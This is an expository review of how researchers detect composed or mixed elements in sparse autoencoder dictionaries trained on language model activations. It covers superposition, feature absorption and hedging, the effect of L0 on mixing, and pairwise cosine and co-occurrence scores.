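# Detecting Compositional Structure Among Learned Dictionary Elements

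## What would it mean for a dictionary element to be composed of simpler ones?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list called a dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to take neural networks apart into pieces a person can understand, often treat the dictionary's elements as basic units. They label each element, for example "Arabic text", and use the labels to explain what the model does. But some elements may be composed of simpler ones. An element for "blue square" might just be the elements for "blue" and "square" added together. Several methods test for this, and what each can find depends on how "composed" is defined.

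### Activations and superposition

Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text into a vector of numbers called an activation. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, the vector has 768 entries. These vectors are hard to interpret one entry, or neuron, at a time because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

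*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed an explanation. It starts from the linear representation hypothesis, under which each feature (a property that the model itself represents) corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. These directions need not line up with neurons or be exactly perpendicular. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent far more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others whose directions overlap with it look faintly active too.

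Storing more features than there are dimensions causes little interference as long as few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

### The sparse autoencoder

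If superposition is the right account, the directions exist but nobody has a list of them. An SAE is an attempt to recover one. It has two halves, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write as follows (with the decoder's sum spelled out):

$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

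The encoder, in the upper equation, turns an activation x into a list of non-negative numbers f(x), one for each dictionary element; the function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each number by that element's direction and adds up the results. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty S on lists that are not sparse, with λ setting the exchange rate between the two. (Some variants have no penalty and simply keep the k largest numbers.)

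A latent is one element of the dictionary, consisting of a decoder direction and the encoder's rule for when the latent is active. The dictionary size, or width, is the number of latents, and the L0 is the average number active on one input. Leask and colleagues used eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. The L0 stayed between about 35 and 44, so the widest dictionary describes each token with roughly as many latents as the narrow ones, drawn from a much larger set.

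The training objective rewards accurate, sparse reconstructions. It has no term for matching latents to the model's features, so training does not guarantee that a given latent corresponds to one.

### Six latents or nine

The standard illustration comes from *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024). In it, a model represents each coloured shape as a colour (red, green or blue) and a shape (circle, square or triangle). An SAE with six latents can have one for each value, so two are active on every input, such as "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine latents can instead have one for each pair, so only one, such as "blue square", is active at a time.

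Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, since the direction for "blue square" is the sum of the directions for "blue" and "square". The nine-latent dictionary is sparser, so the training objective favours it if there is room for nine latents. But it is the worse description of this model, because its labels, though easy to assign, don't show that the model handles colour separately from shape. The difference in size grows quickly as attributes are added. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes take thirty latents if each colour, shape and size has its own, and a thousand if each combination does. Smith compares the resulting catalogue to the number system of Borges's character Funes, in which every number has its own name.

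The nine latents still show some evidence of being composed of simpler features. Adding the vectors for "blue square" and "red circle" gives the same result as adding those for "blue circle" and "red square", which would not happen with nine unrelated directions.

### Direction, activation and effect

In the colour and shape example, "blue square" is a combination of simpler elements in the direction it adds, the inputs on which it is active and, presumably, its effect on the model's output. An element in a real dictionary can be a combination in only some of these respects.

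A latent is composed in its *direction* if its decoder direction is close to a weighted sum of a few others. The number must be small because 768 independent directions are enough to build any vector in a 768-dimensional space. A single equation also doesn't determine which directions are the simpler ones. Blue square is blue plus square, but blue is equally blue square minus square. Elhage and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to define a feature. "Cat" and "car" seemed to them to be features, and "cat + car" and "cat − car" seemed to be mixtures, yet "cat" is exactly half the sum of those two mixtures. Identifying the simpler directions requires further evidence, such as how few directions account for the whole dictionary or which candidates appear alone in the data.

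A latent is composed in its *activation* if it is active exactly when several other properties are present together, or only on inputs with a more general property, but not on all of them. A composed direction does not guarantee this. The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein, whose direction Leask and colleagues broke down into pieces they labelled scientists, famous people and German, among others. Those three properties also fit Max Planck, so a latent that is active only for Einstein is not active whenever they occur together.

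Finally, a latent is composed in its *effect* if removing it changes the model's output by the sum of the changes from removing each part. A composed direction would guarantee this if everything downstream were linear, but neural networks are not linear. Suppose a later neuron outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 1.5, and "blue" and "square" each supply an input of 1. Either alone produces 0 and both together produce 0.5, so the effect of the pair is not the sum of the separate effects.

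In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) address the simpler question of whether two latents are similar, and define separate measures for directions, activations and effects. The similarity of directions is the cosine between the two decoder directions (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular). The similarity of activations is the average product of the two latents' activation values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For effects, they subtract each latent's contribution from the activation, record how the output changes, and compare the two changes.

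They then prove that similarity of direction and similarity of activation do not constrain each other, even in SAEs that reconstruct perfectly. Two latents can share one direction but divide the inputs between them, which gives a cosine of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. Two latents can also add perpendicular directions but always be active together in fixed proportion, which gives a cosine of 0 and an activation similarity of 1. Even latents with perpendicular directions can have the same effect, because later layers can map both directions onto the same change in output. A method that reads only the decoder weights can therefore establish composition of directions, but not of activations or effects. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) warns, conversely, that two latents that each have a low cosine with a third can still together push the activation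 into the region where the third becomes active.

### "A and B", "a kind of B", "nearly B"

Composition is also easy to confuse with two other relations between latents.

"Blue square" is a case of *A and B*. The latent is active only when both properties are present, but each property also occurs without the other, as in blue circles and red squares.

"Greyhound" and "dog" form a *hierarchy*, in which the child, "greyhound", is active only when the parent, "dog", is. "Blue square" is also active only when "blue" is, so we can't distinguish hierarchy from composition by looking at when the two latents are active. The relations differ in what remains when the parent is removed. Removing "blue" from "blue square" leaves "square", which can appear without blue, whereas removing "dog" from "greyhound" leaves whatever distinguishes greyhounds from other dogs, which never appears without a dog.

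The geometry is less help here than one might hope. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, point to an identity that holds whenever a child feature is active only together with its parent. With strengths $z$ and directions $a$,

$$z_{\text{dog}}\, a_{\text{dog}} + z_{\text{grey}}\, a_{\text{grey}} = (z_{\text{dog}} + \lambda z_{\text{grey}})\, a_{\text{dog}} + z_{\text{grey}}\, (a_{\text{grey}} - \lambda a_{\text{dog}})$$

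for any λ of zero or more. Both sides describe the same activation, with the same two latents active on the same inputs. Only the "greyhound" direction has changed, and it can contain more or less of "dog" without any change in sparsity or accuracy. To ask how much of the parent is "really" in the child's direction may be to ask a question without an answer.

The remaining relation is *redundancy*, where latents A and B have almost the same direction. They may be active on the same inputs or on different ones. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a version of the second case that they call feature sharding. Instead of one latent for colour, an SAE may have several, each of which adds the same colour direction but only in its own context, such as a particular syntactic role. A shard's activation is a conjunction of colour and context, but its direction duplicates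 that of the other shards, so whether it counts as composed depends on whether one looks at its activation or its direction.

A similarity score alone doesn't distinguish these relations. Suppose the six directions for colours and shapes are perpendicular and of equal length. Then "blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with "blue", just above the 0.7 at which Zhang and Wang count a pair as redundant. They examined pairs of latents above that threshold in SAEs from five families. On average, the two latents were active on nearly the same tokens in 29.9% of an SAE's pairs and on almost entirely separate tokens in 21.5%. In 15.3%, one latent's tokens fell largely within the other's, a pattern expected from both hierarchy and composition. The remaining 33.3% overlapped partially. One of the separate pairs, from an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, had a latent for "they" and another for "he" and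 "she", with a cosine of 0.76. One could call them near-duplicates, or two children of a parent ("third-person pronoun").

The confusion between overlap and composition also appears in metrics. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way of training SAEs with less overlap between latents, measures "feature composition" by taking each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent and averaging over the dictionary. It takes a high average to indicate "a lack of atomicity". This score measures overlap reasonably well but composition poorly. In the worked example, the six-latent dictionary scores 0 and the nine-latent one 0.5, as they should, but a dictionary with two copies of each of the six simple latents would score 1 even though it contains no composed latents.

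### What researchers have meant by "atomic"

An atomic latent is not a combination of simpler units, but researchers disagree about what those units are and who chooses them. Much early SAE work was motivated by the hope that the model itself determines the units. Bricken and colleagues found it natural to think that there is a "basic set" of meaningful directions from which the more complex ones arise. Leask and colleagues turn this hope into a standard. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no alternative versions of it), complete (it leaves no feature out) and atomic (its members do not divide into smaller components). A dictionary could therefore be atomic and still miss half of the model's features.

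Leask and colleagues cite Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) for the idea of indivisibility. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* defines it formally for features that may occupy several dimensions. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its dimensions splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or (roughly) never active together, such as different breeds of dog. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible. The days of the week are close to irreducible. In GPT-2 and the larger language model Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found them arranged in a circle, which takes two dimensions and has no natural axes.

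This definition does not apply well to SAE latents, because a single decoder direction has only one dimension, which makes every latent trivially irreducible. A direction can also be a sparse sum of others without being composed of them. In the plane of the weekday circle, for example, the direction for Monday is a weighted sum of those for Sunday and Tuesday, but that doesn't mean Monday is made of Sunday and Tuesday.

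Zhang and Wang let the person doing the explaining, rather than the model, decide what counts as atomic. They define an atomic unit as a basic coordinate to which one assigns credit for an output directly, "without further decomposition within the chosen explanatory interface", and they fix the set of target concepts in advance at a stated level of detail. "Einstein" can therefore be atomic in an explanation about people but not in one about nationalities and professions. In their view, a good dictionary has one latent per concept and one concept per latent, full coverage, no latents that are never active, and few active at once.

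Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, is somewhere in between. An atomic latent, for him, represents a single coherent concept from a single underlying subspace of the model's representations, which sounds like a fact about the model, but he allows that "Einstein" may be a good use of a dictionary element anyway. His own examples are of a different kind. One is a latent active on the word "too" both where it means "excessively" and where it means "also". That is *A or B*, an ambiguous latent, and splitting it is a different job from breaking up *A and B*. (Peng and colleagues use "atomic" in yet another sense, for the members of a most economical dictionary that they prove to be unique under certain assumptions.)

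Smith doubts that the model-based reading can be made to work in general. He asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of the breeds, whether "dog" and "greyhound" are both simple, and whether one is simpler than the other. He has since written that he should have been more confident in his criticism of the strong hypothesis that a large enough catalogue of interpretable features would completely describe a model. Researchers can still search for composed latents, but his questions limit what a result can mean. Reporting that a latent is "not atomic" means little unless the report also states which candidate parts were considered and whether the combination is one of directions, activations or effects.

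### Steering, monitoring and circuits

Nine latents instead of six may be acceptable to people who only want to label a model's activations, but latents that blend concepts cause problems in steering, where a researcher adds a latent's direction to the activations to change what the model does. If the direction blends two concepts, Levinson notes, the intervention encourages the intended behaviour but also affects contexts related to the other concept. For example, someone who uses a "blue square" latent to get more blue will also get more squares.

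Monitoring has the opposite problem, in that a latent can fail to activate when it should. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for numerical quantities that stops responding to dates and percentages once the dictionary has learned separate latents for them. Researchers call this feature absorption. A monitor that relied on the general latent would miss the dates and percentages, and the latent's label would not show that they were excluded.

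In circuit analysis, researchers trace an output back through the latents that contributed to it, so they can only explain the output in terms of those latents. Zhang and Wang point out that if colour is spread over shards, the analysis credits whichever shard's context applies each time colour matters, and the concept of colour never appears in the explanation. With composed latents, a model that applies one rule to everything blue would appear to have a separate rule for each blue shape.

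## Why does sparse training produce composed elements?

The nine-latent dictionary for coloured shapes is sparser than the six-latent one, and SAE training rewards sparsity. We can work out the size of that reward and its drawbacks using only two features.

### The price of a combination

Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1. Each is present on a fraction p of inputs, independently of the other, and always with strength 1. A dictionary with one latent for A and one for B has an L0 of 2p. A dictionary with three latents, for "only A", "only B" and "A and B", never has more than one active, so its L0 is the probability that at least one feature is present, which is 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². At p = 0.3, the second dictionary's L0 is 0.51, compared with 0.60 for the first, and both reconstruct every input perfectly.

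Many SAEs penalise the sum of the activation values (the L1 cost) rather than the number of active latents. The saving is then smaller. A and B added together have length √2, and decoder directions normally have length 1, so the combined latent needs an activation of √2. The average cost is

$$2p(1-p) + \sqrt{2}\,p^2 = 2p - (2-\sqrt{2})\,p^2,$$

which at p = 0.3 is about 0.55, against 0.60 for separate latents.

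Adding a latent for "A and B" lowers the L0 only if the separate latents for A and B are inactive when both features are present. A negative encoder weight on B turns off the "only A" latent when B is present. If all three latents were active together, the L0 would increase.

Combining A and B in one latent reduces L0 by the probability that they occur together. With p = 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5, they occur together on 19.5% of inputs, and L0 falls to about 0.41. Combining features that never occur together doesn't reduce L0, and combining two independent features that each occur on 1% of inputs saves only one active latent per 10,000 inputs. Most features of language are probably rare, so sparsity gives little reason to combine unrelated ones.

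A latent for the combination of A and B takes up an extra slot in the dictionary, which could have gone to some other feature. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that training will sometimes make this trade. In his example, A and B are common, a third feature C is rare, and the SAE has three latents. If one latent goes to the combination of A and B, C has none, and the reconstruction is wrong whenever C is present. With the numbers above and a penalty weight of 0.1, this still lowers the total loss if C is present on fewer than about 0.6% of inputs. With a weight of 0.3, the threshold is about 2%.

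A wider dictionary has room for C, but Till pointed out that an SAE may not use the extra latents for it. If A and B occur in varying proportions, the SAE can instead use them for "mostly A with some B", "mostly B with some A" and so on.

Till thought this could explain feature splitting, in which one broad latent in a small SAE is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Bricken and colleagues had found a latent for "the" in mathematical prose in an SAE with 512 latents. In one with 16,384, they found one latent for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that the model's own features might be even finer. Till suggested instead that the model has ordinary features for "the", for mathematics and for topology, and that wider SAEs have room for longer combinations of them. Both accounts predict latents that become more specific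 and have similar directions, so we can't tell from splitting alone which is right.

Till proposed penalizing overlap between decoder directions, then checking whether the direction for "the" in mathematical prose is the sum of the two simpler directions that emerge. A reader of his post tried such a penalty on a one-layer model. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at a similar L0, so the overlap was not essential for accurate reconstruction. The trial did not establish whether the new latents were the simpler directions Till was looking for.

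### Composed pairs in two dimensions

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested Till's argument on a toy network whose features they had chosen. The network had four features, x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂, but only two hidden dimensions. Each input contained one x and one y, like a colour and a shape. The network stored x₁ and x₂ as opposite directions along one axis, and y₁ and y₂ as opposite directions along the perpendicular one. Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs on the hidden activations.

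When the two strengths on each input were always equal, the SAEs strongly favoured diagonal directions, which stand for pairs such as x₂ with y₁. Anders and colleagues trained five SAEs at one setting, and only one had a latent for even a single true feature. The four pairs are all that ever occurs in this data, so the result is not very surprising, and they called the data contrived. But the SAEs found the pairs even more cleanly when the two strengths varied independently, across almost all the learning rates and penalties tested.

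The L1 penalty accounts for this. With latents along the axes, an activation with strengths x and y has a penalty of x + y. With latents along the diagonals, the penalty is √2 times the larger of the two. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the diagonals have a slightly lower average penalty (0.94 versus 1), even though both dictionaries need two active latents for nearly every input.

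In a further experiment, 75% of the inputs contained a single feature. More SAEs found the true features, but many still did not, and no learning rate or penalty reliably helped. If the network stores the features in the same way as before, a dictionary of the true features now has a lower loss than the composed one, about 0.63 against 0.77. The composed latents that remained therefore look like failures of optimisation rather than a result of the objective itself.

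The set-up is also unusually favorable to composition. Two sets of two features make four pairs, so representing the pairs takes no more dictionary elements than representing the features, whereas two sets of ten would make a hundred pairs from twenty features. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the true features when the sets are large, unless particular pairs are strongly correlated.

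Adding Till's overlap penalty did not help. The four diagonal directions are the four true directions rotated by 45 degrees, so the angles between them are the same. A detector that uses only those angles therefore cannot distinguish the two dictionaries.

### When one feature implies another

Combining independent features takes an extra slot, but combining a parent and child does not, because of the identity that made the "greyhound" direction ambiguous. Subtracting λ times the parent's direction from the child's, and adding λ times the child's activation to the parent's, leaves the sum the same. This holds for any λ, but the result describes a possible SAE only if the parent's new activation is never negative. Peng and colleagues restrict λ to zero or more because they allow a child to be stronger than its parent. If the child is never stronger, λ can go down to −1. A negative λ also requires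 the parent to be present whenever the child is, since a child on its own would make the parent's new activation negative.

In this example, "starts with S" is the parent and "snake" is the child, both with strength 1. The word "snake" always starts with S, so every row below reconstructs it perfectly.

| λ | Activation of "starts with S" on the word "snake" | Direction of the "snake" latent | Latents active |
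|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | snake | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | snake + ½ starts with S | 2 |
| −1 | 0 | snake + starts with S | 1 |

In all three cases, the "starts with S" latent is active at full strength on "silver", which has no latent of its own in this example. At λ = −1, it looks like a detector of words that start with S, except that it misses "snake". This is feature absorption, which makes the child's direction composed and keeps the parent from activating on the child's inputs.

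*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which named the effect, proves that the L1 penalty falls steadily as the child takes over more of the parent's direction. In the proof, the child's direction grows longer as this happens, and the penalty on "snake" drops from 2 to 1. If the direction is rescaled to length 1, the penalty drops from 2 to √2, still falling at every step. Gradient descent can therefore move towards absorption gradually. The L0 falls only at the end, when the parent is completely inactive.

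Their toy experiment used four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features could occur only together with the common one, the SAE absorbed the common feature, while the two remaining latents stayed correct. The same pattern appeared in a 12-feature version using an SAE that has no L1 penalty but keeps a fixed average number of latents active, because absorption frees an active latent to represent something else.

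Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied, its latent had an activation of 0.22 on an input where both features had strength 1, and was inactive when the parent's strength was 0.75. Absorption can also occur when the child sometimes appears without the parent. In another run, the child occurred alone 5% of the time, and the parent's latent had an activation of 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone.

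Chanin and colleagues found a real case in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One SAE for layer 3 has a latent (the S latent) that is active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word is active instead. To test whether the "short" latent carries the spelling information, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose weights give a direction for "starts with S". The cosine between the "short" latent and that direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the S latent's. But the "short" latent was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Removing it sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. Removing it had no significant effect once the probe's direction had been taken out of it.

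Absorption is hard to find from directions alone because a cosine of 0.12 is easy to dismiss as noise. Chanin and colleagues instead looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly, but where the main latents did not activate and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the output. By this measure, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. The measure probably undercounts absorption because it ignores partial absorption and cases in which several latents share the parent's direction.

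### Too few latents

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that narrowing a dictionary to avoid absorption, so that the child feature has no latent, produces another kind of mixture. If two features are correlated and only one has a latent, that latent's direction shifts to include some of the other feature. This effect, which the paper calls feature hedging, comes from the reconstruction error, not from the sparsity penalty.

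The reason is easiest to see with a single latent that is active exactly when A is present. The squared error is smallest when the latent's direction equals the average difference between inputs with A and inputs without it:

$$d = a_A + \big[P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)\big]\,a_B.$$

The term in brackets is zero only if A and B are independent. This simple account matches what Chanin and colleagues found when they trained one-latent SAEs on two features.

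| Relation | P(B given A) | P(B given not A) | Predicted amount of B | What the latent contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | A alone |
| B implies A | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | A, with about a quarter as much B |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | A with some B, unless the L1 penalty was strong |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | A with a negative amount of B |

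A strong sparsity penalty helps only in the case of positive correlation, where including B in the encoder activates the latent on some inputs that contain B without A, making its activations less sparse. If B implies A, no such inputs exist. Including a negative amount of B in the encoder never makes the latent more active.

Hedging mixes B into both the encoder and the decoder, whereas absorption subtracts the child from the parent's encoder but leaves the parent's decoder direction clean. To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They also trained the original SAE for just as long without the new latents. If the original latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should lose whatever the new latents now represent. Chanin and colleagues therefore measured how much the original latents' decoder directions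 differed between the two SAEs along the new latents' directions, then subtracted the same measurement along random directions.

In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much stronger at widths of 4,096 and below, but it was still present at 65,536. One added latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the added latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used for style sheet links and other kinds of links.

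Narrow dictionaries therefore show more hedging, and wide ones show more absorption. Peng and colleagues relate both effects to the number of latents that a family of features receives. Suppose the model has features for "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little "dog" and "cat". With two, the best directions are "pet + dog" and "pet + cat", and no latent is active for pets in general. With three, each feature can have its own latent if enough latents can be active at once. On this view, parent features such as "pet" that disappear as a dictionary grows should return when it grows further.

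### Too few active latents

That proviso matters even when the dictionary has a latent for every feature. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built synthetic data from five features, each present on 40% of inputs, for an average of two per input. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each mixed in some of the first feature but none of each other. When the correlations were negative, these latents mixed in a negative amount of the first feature, and when there was no correlation, they mixed in none of it.

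The training objective rewards mixing correlated features. In a larger experiment with 50 features, an average of 11 present at a time, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with an L0 of 5. Its latents mixed correlated features, and its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features held to the same L0. With only five latents to describe about eleven features, a latent that includes part of a correlated feature reconstructs the input better on average than one that leaves it out. Researchers who choose between SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0 would therefore pick the mixed dictionary over the correct one.

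An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but less destructively. At an L0 of 18 many latents were still correct, whereas at 5 every latent was affected. Starting too high and lowering the L0 to 11 during training gave the right features, but starting too low and raising it did not, which suggests that the mixed solution is hard to leave once learned.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and measured how much decoder directions overlapped on average. The overlap rose sharply when the L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers built on a few latents also worked best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100, so this kind of mixing may be widespread in the dictionaries researchers study.

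Still, an L0 of 200 is not right for every latent. In the absorption experiments, first-letter latents were cleanest at an L0 between 25 and 50 in the earlier layers of Gemma 2 2B and between 50 and 100 in the later ones, and the best L0 varied by letter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a single L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

### What a detector should find

If these accounts are right, composed latents should be concentrated among features that often occur together, especially children whose parents are always present. A detector should also report more mixing when the L0 is clearly too low. Rare, unrelated features are a useful control, since a method that often finds them combined is probably producing false positives. The effect of width is harder to predict, because widening a dictionary reduces hedging but makes room for absorption and for combinations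 such as "the" in topology.

The search also has to allow for parts whose latents are inactive when the whole is active. A combined latent reduces the sparsity penalty only because the latents for its parts are inactive, and an absorbed parent latent is inactive on exactly the inputs where its child replaces it. Looking for latents that are often active together will therefore miss the clearest cases. Better evidence is an active latent whose direction contains the part, on inputs where an independent test, such as a probe, detects the part but the part's own latent is inactive.

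Mixtures from hedging or a low L0, by contrast, can contain small amounts of many features, some negative, so a method that describes each direction as a positive sum of a few others will describe them poorly. With hedging, the missing feature may have no latent in the dictionary, so a search among the existing latents cannot find it. In the experiment by Anders and colleagues, all four latents could be composed and none of the parts had a latent. They could tell that the tidy set of directions was wrong only because they had planted the features.

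## What can comparing elements two at a time show?

The simplest tests for composition take two latents and compute one number from their decoder directions or from the inputs on which they are active. It is feasible to do this for every pair in a dictionary, even one with 65,536 latents and about 2.1 billion pairs. The scores help find related latents but are less useful for working out how they are related. For example, "blue", "square" and "blue square" are three latents, and a score for any two of them leaves out the third.

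### Cosine between decoder directions

The most common score is the cosine between two decoder directions:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert d_j \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between two latents' decoder directions can be computed from the decoder weights alone. Leask and colleagues preferred it to comparing activations because it takes less compute and reflects what each latent adds to the reconstruction. They compared the two measures on GPT-2 Small SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents and found that, among pairs with a cosine above 0.5, one accounted for 87% of the variance in the other.

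That range is right for finding near-duplicates, but a composed latent's cosines with its parts can easily fall below it. If a direction is the sum of n perpendicular parts of equal length, its cosine with each part is 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two parts, 0.5 for four and 0.32 for ten.

Whether a low cosine can be distinguished from chance depends on the number of dimensions. Cosines between random directions in d dimensions scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. The cosine of 0.12 between the "short" latent and the "starts with S" direction is therefore almost six standard deviations from zero.

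In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison for a whole dictionary trained on the image model DINO. They compared the cosines between its directions with those between random directions and those in a Grassmannian arrangement, which keeps the largest overlap between any two directions as small as possible. The learned directions were less evenly spread than the Grassmannian ones, which suggested that they form clusters. But composition is only one of several reasons latents can cluster.

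### The "feature composition" score

For a dictionary of m latents, the "feature composition" score mentioned earlier, which averages each latent's highest cosine, is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j \neq i} \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses this average to measure feature composition, on the grounds that latents with similar directions represent similar information. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) and *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) use it for the same purpose. Zhang and Wang, however, treat a high decoder cosine as a sign of redundancy.

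Neither reading is safe, because very different dictionaries can have the same average. Each of these three scores 0.5:

| Dictionary | Why it scores 0.5 | Relation between similar latents |
|---|---|---|
| Nine coloured shapes, such as "blue square" | Each latent shares a colour or a shape with others | Composed of some of the same parts |
| Several dog breeds, each "dog" plus an equally long perpendicular direction of its own | Any two breeds share "dog" | Siblings with one parent |
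| Two pairs of exact duplicates and four unrelated latents | Four latents score 1 and four score 0 | Duplicates |

A low score doesn't rule out composition either. A dictionary with only "blue square" and "red circle" scores 0, since the two have no part in common.

Peng and colleagues found a real example of siblings. They trained SAEs on embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts, and picked out latents for words with particular prefixes, such as "ab" and "ap". The median cosine between these latents was 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in one with 131,072. Their explanation is that each of these latents in the smaller SAE includes some of the direction for "starts with a", which has its own latent in the larger one. (The larger SAE also had twice as many latents active per text, so width may not be the only cause.) If they are right, the raised cosine does indicate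 composed directions in the smaller SAE, but it is between latents such as "ab" and "ap", neither of which is part of the other.

The score is also easy to lower without finding better features. Jin and colleagues compared four kinds of SAE, each with 65,536 latents, on Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a standard SAE that fixes the average number of active latents, and Matryoshka SAEs train several nested dictionaries at once. OrtSAE penalises high cosines between decoder directions. C²R, their own method, penalises activation in latents with similar directions, which also pushes the directions apart. The numbers below are averages over five training runs.

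| Method | Average maximum cosine | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 |
| C²R | 0.099 | 0.066 |

Jin and colleagues take the low cosine for C²R to mean that its latents are more atomic. But 65,536 random directions in the same space, which are not atomic features, would score about 0.09 by a standard approximation. The methods also rank differently in the two columns. Absorption makes a child's direction composed, yet the Matryoshka SAE has the least absorption and nearly twice the average cosine of OrtSAE and C²R. OrtSAE and C²R both push cosines down during training, so their low scores are weak evidence that they have separated composed latents into parts. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that distinct features can have moderately similar directions, and that their penalty may suppress such features.

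### Comparing differences

A more specific sign of composition is a difference that repeats. If the difference between "blue square" and "red square" is the same as the difference between "blue circle" and "red circle", the four directions form a parallelogram. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such parallelograms by computing the differences between all pairs of decoder directions for Gemma 2 2B and grouping similar ones, but they found mostly noise.

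To find out why, they examined the model's own activations for word pairs with a known relation, such as countries and their capitals. Irrelevant properties such as word length distorted the parallelograms, since "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" or "Bern". After they removed such properties with linear discriminant analysis, the differences between paired words lined up much better. But this technique requires knowing which pairs share a relation, and it finds the projection that groups those pairs most tightly. It is therefore better suited to confirming a suspected parallelogram than to finding one among thousands of unlabelled latents.

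### How often two latents are active together

Other scores ignore directions and compare when latents are active. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If A and B are active on fractions $p_A$ and $p_B$ of inputs, and both are active on a fraction $p_{AB}$, then

$$\varphi = \frac{p_{AB} - p_A\,p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}.$$

It is 1 if they are always active together, 0 if they are independent and negative if they tend to avoid each other.

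Li and colleagues compared phi with four other measures of co-occurrence on an SAE with about 16,000 latents. They counted two latents as occurring together if both activated above 1 somewhere in the same 256-token block. They then grouped the latents by co-occurrence and, separately, by decoder cosine. Phi gave the best match between the two groupings, 954 standard deviations better than the match with shuffled labels. One group consisted of latents active mainly in documents with code or mathematics.

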